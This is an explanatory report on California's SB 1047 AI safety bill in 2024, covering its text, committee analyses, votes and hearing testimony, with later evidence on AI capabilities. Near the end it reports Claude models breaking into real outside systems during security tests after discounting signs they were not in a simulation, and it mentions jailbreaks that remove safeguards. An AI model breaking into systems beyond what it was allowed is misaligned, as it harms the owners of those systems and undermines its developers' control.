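# Committee hearings and testimony on California's SB 1047 in 2024

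## The bill and the committee process in 2024

California State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on February 7, 2024. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and to guard against that harm. In California, a bill's *sponsor* is an outside organisation that proposes or backs it and works on it with its author, the legislator who carries it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research nonprofit in San Francisco; Economic Security California Action, whose main concern in backing the bill was the market power of Amazon, Google and Microsoft; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy. Both houses passed the bill in late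 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) singled out his concern about which models it covered. In 2025, Newsom signed a narrower successor by Wiener, SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and report information.

SB 1047's wording changed a great deal as it moved through the legislature. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists twelve texts from introduction to the final version, nine of them dated July 3 or earlier. A witness who criticised the bill in April was addressing a rather different text from one who criticised it in July, so this section begins with the version the first committee considered.

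### The text of March 20, 2024

Wiener replaced the bill's February text on March 20, two weeks before the first hearing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) outlines the new text most clearly. It is a *committee analysis*, a report that committee staff publish before a hearing to explain a bill, its problems, any proposed amendments and who supports or opposes it.

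The duties applied to *covered models*, which were AI models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on data. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, and the total used in training measures how much computing a model took. Wiener explained to the committee that average performance rises predictably with that total. He wrote that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, about a tenth of the threshold, and that safety tests on them had found warning signs but no dangerous abilities yet. By his figures, the bill covered no model that existed in early 2024.

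A fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get more performance from the same computing. The text therefore also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained above the threshold in 2024. Staff thought this wording was unclear. The text had no cost condition yet (the $100 million figure came later), although Encode Justice estimated that a model of this size would cost at least that much to develop.

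What developers had to look for was a *hazardous capability*, meaning that someone could use the model to enable one of these harms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that someone makes or uses
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more
- damage on the same scale by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be criminal for a person
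- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

The harm also had to be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model, so a model that only repeated information found in a library would not meet the definition. But a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. The March text called the harms *critical harms*, and Assembly staff rebuilt the bill around that term in June.

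Before training began, a developer had to decide whether it could make a *positive safety determination*. This was a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A developer could make the finding, for example, if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general capability, than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had its own determination. It then certified the finding to the state under penalty of perjury. A developer that erred in good faith stayed in compliance if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties.

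A developer that could not make the finding could still train the model if it took certain precautions. These included cybersecurity good enough to keep sophisticated attackers from stealing the weights, and the ability to carry out a *full shutdown*, which meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every machine in the developer's custody or control. The developer also needed a written *safety and security protocol*, its plan for testing the model and preventing critical harm. The protocol had to describe the tests and the results that would count as reassuring, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and state when the developer would shut the model down. Senior staff had to be responsible for carrying it out. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained despite these precautions.

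Once training ended, the developer had to test the model and try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it had to put reasonable safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model, and it could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It also had to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace harmful actions to the model and the user responsible. A senior officer had to certify compliance each year, and the developer had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

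Models modified by other people were harder for the bill to cover. It defined a *derivative model* as a copy of an existing model, altered or not, or a combination of one with other software. This included models that had undergone *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on new data. The duties before training fell on the original developer, not on whoever adapted the model. The original developer also had to set reasonable requirements for people who built on its model, and guard against someone turning it into a derivative that caused a critical harm. This was a considerable demand on companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

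Developers would send their certificates and incident reports to a new office in the state's Department of Technology, the Frontier Model Division. It would publish summaries of what developers certified, issue guidance and standards, accredit outside certifiers and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It would also draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability. Fees from developers would fund the office.

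The bill also applied to companies that rent out computing power. It required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, record the means of payment and the internet addresses used, assess whether the customer meant to deploy such a model, and keep the records for seven years. A cluster had to have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, a rate at which 10^26 operations take about eleven and a half days. Cluster operators, and developers selling access to covered models, also had to publish uniform prices and not discriminate unlawfully among buyers. Economic Security California Action had argued that this part would protect start-ups.

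Consultants to the Department of Technology were to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would support research into the safe deployment of large models and widen access to the field. The project depended on funding from the Legislature in a later budget.

The Attorney General was to enforce the act by suing when there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating it. A court could order a developer to delete a model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties were capped at 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. Defendants faced joint and several liability, which lets the state collect the whole sum from any one of them. In some circumstances, a court could also disregard a corporate structure that shielded affiliated companies.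 The bill protected employees from retaliation for telling the Attorney General about violations.

### How a bill moves

According to a chart from the California Assembly, no committee may hear a bill until the 31st day after its introduction. In the meantime, the Rules Committee assigns it to policy committees by subject. SB 1047 went to two in the Senate, Judiciary and Governmental Organization, and later to two in the Assembly, Privacy and Consumer Protection and then Judiciary. A bill that costs the state money must also pass each house's fiscal committee, called Appropriations, and California Globe puts the share of bills that do so at 75 to 80 percent. The committee may put a costly bill on its *suspense file*, a list of bills that it holds back and decides on at a single hearing.

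Committee staff publish an analysis a few days before each hearing, sometimes only the day before. The California Senate explains in its public guide that "analyses are important because committee members read them". The SB 1047 analyses mattered more than this suggests. The analysis for the April 2 hearing was 38 pages long and quoted at length from supporters' and opponents' letters. In June, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also appended to its analysis the full text of the bill as its staff proposed to amend it.

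New wording gets into a bill in two ways. The author can file amendments between hearings, which the house adopts without a committee hearing, as the trade body NSITSP (2022) explains in its legislative glossary. The bill's official history then reads "from committee with author's amendments". A committee can also adopt amendments as part of its vote, often after staff have negotiated them with the author, and the history then reads "do pass as amended". SB 1047 had eight amended texts between March 20 and July 3, four from each process. Committee amendments can confuse anyone following the documents, because members vote on the printed bill plus amendments described in the analysis or at the hearing, and the new text is printed only afterwards. For the April 2 vote, it was printed six days later.

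At a hearing, the author presents the bill, witnesses speak, members ask questions and the author closes. Thomas Umberg, the chair of Senate Judiciary, set out his ground rules at the April 2 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Unless he announced otherwise, each side had two main witnesses with two minutes each. Everyone else could give only their name, affiliation and position, which he called *me-too testimony*. People with further points could write to the committee. The main witnesses therefore had eight minutes in total, which is very little for a bill this complex and explains why so much of the substance is in letters and staff reports.

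Not all members hear those eight minutes, because legislators often leave to present their own bills in other committees that meet at the same time. Umberg began that afternoon without a quorum and took testimony on a bill about electric appliances while members arrived. A committee may do this, but a joint rule of the two houses, quoted by California Globe, forbids it to pass a bill out without a quorum. After the first roll call on the appliance bill, Umberg announced "8-0" and put the bill "on call", which left the roll open so that absent members could add their votes later. A final tally therefore does not show who was present for the testimony.

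A bill that clears its committees goes to the floor for a vote by the full house, then repeats the process in the other house. If the second house amends it, the first must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the governor. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes to SB 1047 on August 29, by a vote of 30 to 9.

### Counting the votes

A committee passes a bill by a majority of its whole membership, not just of those voting, according to the pension association SACRS's *Legislative Process*. The same rule applies on the floor, where SB 1047 needed votes from 21 of 40 senators and 41 of 80 Assembly members. "Not voting has the same impact as a no vote," Umberg told reporters in CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill*. His own fentanyl bill had died in committee when four Democrats did not vote.

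The Legislature records both absent members and those who choose not to vote as "no vote recorded", and CalMatters (2024) found 45 bills in the 2023–24 session that died because of such entries. Some of the members were ill or travelling. Others were waiting for amendments or did not want to offend a colleague whose vote they would need. Democrats, the majority party, almost never vote no and usually dissent by not voting, but the tally alone does not show whether a member chose not to vote or was absent.

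The table lists every vote on SB 1047 from April 2 to July 2. CalMatters' *SB 1047* reproduces the official history, which confirms the dates and counts of all six votes to pass the bill but gives no count for the procedural vote of May 6. That count and the figures for members without a recorded vote come from LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The last column is calculated from the number of members in each roll call.

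| Date (2024) | Body | Text before the members | Ayes–noes | No vote recorded | Ayes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | Senate Judiciary | March 20, with amendments printed April 8 | 9–0 | 2 | 6 |
| April 23 | Senate Governmental Organization | April 16 | 11–0 | 5 | 9 |
| May 6 | Senate Appropriations (to suspense file) | April 30 | 7–0 | 0 | n/a |
| May 16 | Senate Appropriations | April 30, with amendments printed May 16 | 5–0 | 2 | 4 |
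| May 21 | Senate floor | May 16 | 32–1 | 7 | 21 |
| June 18 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | June 5, with amendments printed June 20 | 8–0 | 3 | 6 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary | June 20, with amendments printed July 3 | 9–1 | 2 | 7 |

Across the six votes to pass the bill, members cast two no votes and left 21 votes unrecorded. The bill was never in much danger, though it would have failed in Senate Appropriations, where it passed 5–0, if two of those five members had not voted.

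Seven senators had no recorded vote on SB 1047 on May 21. When the bill returned to the Senate on August 29, six of them voted no, and the seventh, Ben Allen, voted aye, as he had in Judiciary in April. The six seem to have quietly opposed the bill in May, but their later votes are not proof, because the text had changed by August and two senators who had voted aye in May, Josh Becker and Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh, also voted no. A single missing vote is also weak evidence of opposition. Scott Wilk had no recorded vote in Judiciary on April 2, but he voted aye in Governmental Organization three weeks later and on the floor both times.

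## How Senate Judiciary staff read the bill

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee devoted about two-thirds of their 38-page analysis to commentary. They almost fully accepted the case for regulating the largest models but were much less satisfied with the bill's wording, though they left most of the fixes to Wiener.

### The case for acting

Staff began with warnings from people who worked on AI. In January 2017, researchers, economists, legal scholars and philosophers met at Asilomar in California and drew up 23 principles for developing AI. One principle concerns risks that are "potentially catastrophic or existential", and staff added emphasis to those words. The California Legislature endorsed the principles in 2018.

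Staff next cited two open letters from 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, had asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm was a sponsor of SB 1047, had published a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatures are good evidence that well-informed people took the danger seriously, but they provide little evidence about whether the particular duties in SB 1047 would reduce it.

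Staff also took an argument for acting before anyone had been hurt from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Scharre wrote that AI advances faster than governments make policy, that the abilities of new systems are hard to predict, and that models spread quickly once they exist. Waiting for concrete harm would therefore almost certainly mean regulating too late.

Staff also argued that SB 1047 required little that was new. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make developers of very large models report on their training, their cybersecurity, who held the weights and how the models performed in tests. SB 1047 used the same computing threshold. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by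 independent experts, and would protect unreleased weights. Staff cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told Congress that his company spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. They concluded that the companies the bill would regulate had already committed to "similar safeguards".

"Similar" slightly overstates the resemblance. The federal order, as staff described it, called for reports. In the passages staff quoted from the voluntary commitments, no company promised to hold back a dangerous model, build a shutdown capability or certify anything under penalty of perjury. But the comparison shows that the industry was already familiar with two of the bill's central requirements, testing models and guarding their weights.

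Opponents drew a different conclusion from the same executive order. A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology was already developing tests for large models. It wanted California to wait until the new US AI Safety Institute had finished its work before considering whether to require protocols tied to those standards. Wiener answered that joint action by Congress and the White House was in doubt.

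Staff wrote out only one passage of new bill text in full, a definition of artificial intelligence. Dozens of AI bills were before the Legislature, and staff wanted them to use the same definition. They compared definitions from California's draft privacy regulations, federal law, NIST, the Organization for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union. With Wiener and others, they settled on an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This combined NIST's phrase "engineered or machine-based" with the international wording and left out the usual examples of outputs, such as predictions and recommendations. The printed bill had described systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but the new text said only that a system "may" operate that way. The change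 mattered little for SB 1047, because computing power and performance determined which models the bill covered.

### The catch-22

The coalition's most damaging charge was that the bill created "a perpetual catch-22" in which nobody could lawfully train a large model. The coalition wrote that a developer had to find its model safe before training it, but could only do so by testing the model, which required training it first.

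Staff replied that the coalition had misread the text. The bill required a developer, before training, to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination". A developer that concluded it could not make one had still met this requirement and could train the model under safeguards. Staff thought most developers would reach that conclusion because the models were likely to be so powerful.

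To illustrate the two branches, suppose a company plans to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. In the first case, a competitor has already made a positive safety determination for a more capable model. If the company expects its own model to be weaker throughout, it can use that comparison to make the same determination before it has anything to test, certify it with its reasons, and start training.

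A company that expects its model to be the most capable anyone has built has nothing to compare it with and cannot reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities. It must therefore put the bill's precautions in place and send its safety and security protocol to the Frontier Model Division. It then trains the model and runs the tests described in the protocol. If the results are good, it can make the determination and certify it. (The deadline was 90 days, but no later than 30 days after commercial release, and staff suggested making this procedure consistent with the one before training.) Even if the results are bad, the company can release the model as long as reasonable safeguards reduce the risk enough.

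On the coalition's actual claim, then, staff were right. The bill did not make a finding of safety the price of permission to train.

But the staff's answer left out a condition they had listed fourteen pages earlier: a developer without a determination could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Such a developer would have to judge that risk before the model existed. This brings back some of the coalition's problem in a weaker form, and how serious it is depends on how one reads the condition. If the condition concerns only the training period, the main dangers are theft, escape and misuse by insiders, and a company can check its own security against those before it starts. But as staff summarised it, the condition had no such time limit and also covered derivative models, so a company that meant to publish its weights might have had to predict what strangers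 would do with them afterwards.

CalChamber made a related complaint about the certificates in its account of its letter to legislators. Developers would sign them under penalty of perjury, it said, yet the certainty they needed was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". That overstates the standard, which was to "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability. A developer with real doubts did not have to certify that its model lacked one. Still, the finding may have been of little use if, as staff expected, most developers could not make it before training. In June, Assembly Privacy Committee staff removed the exemption that had developed from it.

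### What staff found unclear

Staff agreed with the opposition more often when the complaint was about vague wording. Their first example was the "similar performance" rule, which extended the bill to some models below 10^26 operations. The rule relied on the benchmarks "commonly used" for the most advanced models, and staff asked who would decide which benchmarks qualified. The choice could matter a great deal because a model may match a larger one in mathematics but fall well behind it in biology. Wiener promised to work on a clearer test.

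*Covered guidance* was vaguer still. This was the bill's name for the outside rules and advice that developers had to follow, and it included:

- relevant guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division
- industry best practices, including what developers of comparable models did and what relevant experts in universities and nonprofits generally recognised
- relevant safety standards from standards-setting organisations

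A developer would have had to incorporate all of this guidance before deciding whether it could make a positive safety determination, and again when it put safeguards in place. The coalition objected that nobody yet knew what would qualify as a best practice or which standards bodies counted. Wiener answered that he had left the term open on purpose, because the field was still changing and nobody could say in advance what all the right guidelines would be or who would write them. Staff understood the aim but called the current language "arguably overly vague". Wiener's reason is a good one for updating the guidance over time, but it is less convincing as a reason to require developers to follow all of it. Two groups of experts can recommend incompatible practices, and a developer would then have had no obvious way to comply with both.

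Staff also worried that the bill used the word "reasonable" in so many definitions and duties that it would be hard to interpret. They acknowledged that courts routinely apply a standard of reasonableness in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under the bill, though, a company would have to *reasonably* exclude a capability, with a *reasonable* margin for safety, then refrain from training if an *unreasonable* risk remained, and later release the model only with *reasonable* safeguards. Umberg also discussed the bill's legal terms at the hearing.

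One provision was more concrete. Relying on an unreasonable determination did not excuse a developer from its duties, and a determination was unreasonable if it overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in the tests. A risk or weakness was foreseeable only if, by the time of release, it had already been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute, the Frontier Model Division, or an independent standards or testing body that the Institute or the Division cited. A court could check that against published documents. Staff described this provision but did not suggest it as a pattern for the others, which seems a missed opportunity.

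Staff gave little or no answer to some of the opposition's practical complaints. CalChamber argued that developers who publish their weights cannot shut down other people's copies or monitor what those people do, and that liability should rest with the user who intends harm. It also objected that the bill required developers to report a model's "unsafe behavior" without saying what was unsafe. Staff may have reinforced the first complaint by describing a full shutdown as stopping every copy and derivative "on all computers and storage devices" without mentioning that the duty applied only to machines in the developer's custody or control.

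### The Future of Life Institute's requests

The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but wanted it stricter. It asked Wiener to drop the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and for crimes committed by autonomous models. It wrote that testers could hardly estimate damage in dollars during preliminary tests, and that a model able to help attack critical infrastructure deserved attention regardless of the dollar amount. It also wanted property damage to count for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which the bill required mass casualties.

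Staff quoted this request but made no recommendation on it. The institute had a point about measurement, since a test can show that a model can break into a certain kind of system but not how much the break-in would cost a city. Still, without some threshold, a model that helped with a minor cyberattack on a utility could have counted as having a hazardous capability. Staff had also relied on the size of the harms to show how narrow the bill was. A lower figure or a list of types of attack might have met both concerns, but nobody quoted in the analysis proposed either.

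The institute had more success with audits. The March text required developers to ensure they followed their safety protocols, and mentioned audits only "as appropriate". The institute wrote that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It proposed either letting the Frontier Model Division audit developers or requiring audits by independent firms that the Division had certified. Staff wrote that independent audits "may be critical" given how technical the subject was, and suggested that Wiener authorise or require audits by the government or accredited outsiders. They also wanted more resources for the Division. The bill did not require audits until the Assembly Privacy Committee rewrote it in June.

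The institute made a smaller request about CalCompute, which could accept private donations. It feared that money from large AI companies would give them influence over a public project and over later regulation. Staff agreed that the project needed protection from industry capture and suggested stronger transparency and accountability rules. CalCompute was otherwise the least controversial part of the bill, and even Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 1047, praised the project.

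### The threshold after 2024

In its letter, the coalition predicted that computing thresholds like the bill's would be "obsolete within a year". The threshold could become obsolete because it soon covers far too many models or because equally capable models soon fall below it.

The first had not happened a year later, and the threshold of 10^26 operations had barely begun to apply. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, ten months after the hearing. A separate Epoch AI list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, identifies 33 public models above 10^25 operations but gives estimates above 10^26 for only two, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The true number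 may be higher, because the list has no estimate for some leading models, such as OpenAI's o3.

It gets crowded later. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26 operations under three assumptions about investment and competition:

| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

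A regulator with a fixed threshold would need far more staff or permission to raise it. This is a weakness in the bill's design, but it takes several years to appear. Federal officials also treated the figure as current. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports that the US government's AI Diffusion Framework used the same threshold, 10^26 operations, to identify the models it controlled.

The coalition's prediction holds up better on the second count, because the 10^26 threshold alone would have become outdated quickly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, and Epoch AI reports estimates of this gain ranging from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. At those rates, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in early 2024 using between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^25 operations one year later. After two years, it would need at most 3.1 × 10^25,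 less than a third of the threshold.

The bill's drafters had expected this and included the "similar performance" rule to address it. As staff quoted it, the rule compared a new model with one trained above the threshold in 2024, so it would still have covered models that performed similarly but were cheaper to train. But the earliest model above the threshold in Epoch AI's data is one that xAI released in 2025, so a developer would have had to estimate how a hypothetical 2024 model would have scored. Staff were right to ask who would choose the benchmarks, but they did not realise that the rule also had this problem.

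Falling prices support the same conclusion, though less directly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had been falling about 13-fold a year. In an example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and had fallen to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of five to ten times a year. These figures all describe the cost of running a model, not the computing needed to train it, so no one can derive a new legal threshold from them. But they suggest that an ability found only in the largest models one year may be available very cheaply the next.

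### Whether the harms were imaginary

Chamber of Progress attacked the bill's premise. It wrote that SB 1047 made developers speculate about "machines run amok" and other nightmares with "no basis in reality".

Staff answered by citing the extinction statement again and quoting endorsements of the bill from Hinton and Bengio. These show that respected experts shared the fear, but citing them is still an argument from authority. The analysis also contained something closer to direct evidence. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that had tested early versions of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had written that it was "no longer obvious" that more capable systems would be unable to replicate themselves or cause catastrophic harm. Wiener himself said existing models showed only warning signs, so in April 2024 the threat was still a forecast. Chamber of Progress could fairly call it unproven, but saying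 it had no basis was already too strong.

The evidence from 2026 is much better, especially on cyberattacks. That April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding software flaws from writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. On exploits, the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

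The gain in finding flaws is harder to judge. In May 2026, reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. Mythos found only one flaw, of low severity, in curl, a heavily audited code library. The start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. AISLE's result gives some support to the coalition's complaint that the bill equated size with risk. However, the big advance in writing exploits did come from a leading model.

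The developers' position on weapons has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the company treats the model as able to help synthesize known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones, and therefore applies extra biological safeguards. Under the March 2024 text, Anthropic probably could not have certified that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability in this model. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), also published in September, reported the company's statement that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons.

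Experimental evidence is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This bears closely on the bill's condition that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. But the trial used models from the middle of 2025, more than a year older than Opus 5.5, and its results don't cover people with scientific training, such as those Anthropic said it had blocked.

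Anthropic gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. But the company had just disclosed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted signs that they were not. None of the incidents came near $500 million of damage, but they showed that a model can break into systems its developer never meant it to touch, the kind of threat that Chamber of Progress had called "speculative fiction" in 2024.

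## The Senate Judiciary hearing of April 2

SB 1047 was the sixteenth of 22 items on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) for the afternoon. Umberg introduced it as one of the most important bills the committee would consider that year, and said that whatever California did would set the rules for the United States and perhaps beyond. People had asked him to allow more testimony than usual, but the CalMatters transcript shows that he kept to the normal limits because this was only the first step in a long process and anyone could write to the committee.

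Wiener began by accepting the committee's amendments. Besides adding the new definition of AI, they corrected a drafting error. The March text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", so, read literally, it would have let a developer avoid the computing test by waiting until January 2025. According to a footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the words were mistakenly left over from an earlier draft. The amendments also added co-authors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as printed on April 8, lists Senator Richard Roth and committee member Senator Henry Stern.

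Wiener spent much of his speech on how few companies the bill would affect. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he described to his colleagues as "really, really big and powerful". Training such a model would typically cost more than $100 million, he said, and none existed yet. Its developer would have to take basic precautions, such as testing it for safety before release and protecting it against hackers. He also mentioned the whistleblower protections, the identity checks on customers of large computing clusters and an advisory council to support safe open-source AI. He did not mention the certificates under penalty of perjury or the courts' power to order a model's deletion, both of which CalChamber objected to that week.

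He had also brought Chris Painter, METR's policy director, to answer technical questions. Nobody asked him any.

### The four witnesses

Sneha Revanur, who was 19 and had founded Encode Justice as a teenager in San Jose, spoke first. She said that society had failed to control social media, that she had seen her peers become addicted to screens and driven towards suicide, and that AI would change more. Her examples were OpenAI's Sora, which makes realistic video from a short text prompt, and Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a short recording. Fake videos and voices can hurt many people, but neither product illustrates the harms in SB 1047, which started at mass casualties or $500 million of damage. She explained why young people distrusted AI companies better than she explained the bill, although she praised CalCompute as a way to give young innovators a chance to compete.

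Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, said that OpenAI's GPT models had struggled to count to ten four years earlier, and that such systems could now write software, compose music and steer robots. He listed warnings from the month before the hearing, including one from the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission that AI could set off a financial meltdown. He also cited the federal government's concern about cyberattacks and weapons, and the endorsements from Hinton and Bengio. Umberg told him to wrap up before he had explained any of the duties the bill would impose.

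Ronak Daylami, who spoke for CalChamber, had worked in the Legislature for nearly ten years, most recently as chief consultant to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, whose staff would rewrite SB 1047 in June. She said CalChamber shared the bill's goal, but the requirements were vague, impractical and perhaps technically impossible. She objected most to holding a developer responsible for harmful uses even when somebody else gets around the model's safeguards (*jailbreaking*).

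She overstated the requirement when she described a duty to block "any and all conceivably harmful uses". The bill called for reasonable safeguards against a short list of catastrophes. But she was right that a developer could not ignore jailbreaks. To make a positive safety determination, a developer had to allow for changes to the model after training, and the bill explicitly counted removing safeguards as such a change.

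Jess Miers, a computer scientist and adjunct law professor, appeared as senior counsel for Chamber of Progress. She wanted the state to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the people who build models. She argued that the bill would require developers to anticipate misuse by strangers before anyone knew what a model could do. This was close to the catch-22 objection that staff had already answered. She adapted a cybersecurity saying, "if you build it, they will hack it". She added that even developers do not fully understand how their models reach decisions, so they could hardly guarantee that a model was below the hazard threshold.

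Her description of the technology was fair, but her conclusion does not follow. If nobody can tell what a model will do by inspecting it, developers have more reason to test it, and the bill let them proceed with precautions when they could not rule out a hazardous capability. Her other argument, that the bill would protect established companies, was harder to answer, and Umberg came back to it at the end.

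### Min on the state's competence

Dave Min, a Democrat who was elected to Congress that November, asked whether the bill could work. He had a background in banking law and thought regulating AI posed a similar problem to regulating banks. Banks do many complicated things at once and their risks keep changing, so a regulator has to measure the risks while also enforcing the rules. He said state agencies are usually worse at this than federal ones, partly because they pay less and attract fewer of the best people. He cited the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which had reflected poorly on California's bank regulators.

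He feared that if California tried to supervise frontier AI with too little money, the law would become a formality. Companies could say they had complied with California's framework, which might make it harder for other states or the federal government to regulate properly. He later said that lobbyists who opposed SB 1047 might come to like it if compliance turned out to be easy, and then tell Congress that California already had a strong law.

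The comparison with banking is less clear-cut than Min suggested, because the Federal Reserve also supervised Silicon Valley Bank. In a 2023 review, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had failed to make the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Higher federal salaries had not prevented the failure. That is little comfort to California, since it suggests that even a well-funded regulator can miss a fast-growing risk.

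Wiener replied that no government regulates perfectly and that the University of California, though not a regulator, showed what the state could do when it tried. He had a better argument in the bill's design, which was much less intrusive than bank regulation. Some people wanted developers to obtain a licence, or government approval before training or publishing a model, but he had included neither requirement. The bill would set rules for responsible testing and let the Attorney General sue companies that broke them.

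The bill would still have required the state to have considerable expertise. The Frontier Model Division had to issue guidance sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks, and developers had to follow it and ensure that their safety protocols met any further criteria the Division set. If the Division was weak, its guidance would probably be weak too. To win a contested case, the Attorney General might have to convince a court that a company had misjudged its own model, even if the company's engineers disagreed. The state could delay hiring experts by relying on lawsuits after the fact, but it would eventually need them.

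The bill partly addressed the concern about box-ticking, though nobody mentioned this at the hearing. Its duties were in addition to those under other laws, so a company could not have used compliance with SB 1047 as a general defence in court. No clause could address Min's political worry that lobbyists would cite a weak law as a reason not to pass a stronger one.

Min said he would vote for the bill anyway, because AI would advance so much within a year that waiting seemed worse. He asked Wiener, who chaired the Senate's budget committee, to consider limiting the bill to what the state could do well. Nobody at the hearing said what the new office would cost, and estimates came only at the bill's next stages.

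### Whether to wait for Congress

CalChamber argued in writing that the federal government was already dealing with frontier AI and that a separate California law would add to the confusion. The industry coalition went further in its letter and called SB 1047 more far-reaching than any voluntary commitment, federal guidance or foreign law so far. The claim about foreign law is doubtful. The European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act three weeks earlier, and that act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

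Wiener first raised the question of whether to leave AI regulation to Congress in his opening. He asked how many laws Congress had passed on social media and data privacy, and said that the answer settled the matter. After Min's questions, he cited SB 822, the California net neutrality law he wrote in 2018, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. Lobbyists had told him then to leave the issue to Congress. He had answered that he would gladly "pack up shop and go home" if Congress passed a good law, but six years later it still had not. He also told Min that Congress could override SB 1047 whenever it liked.

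The precedent supports only part of Wiener's argument. It shows that a state waiting for Congress to act may wait indefinitely. But a state can control how internet providers treat customers within its borders, while the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent could come from anywhere.

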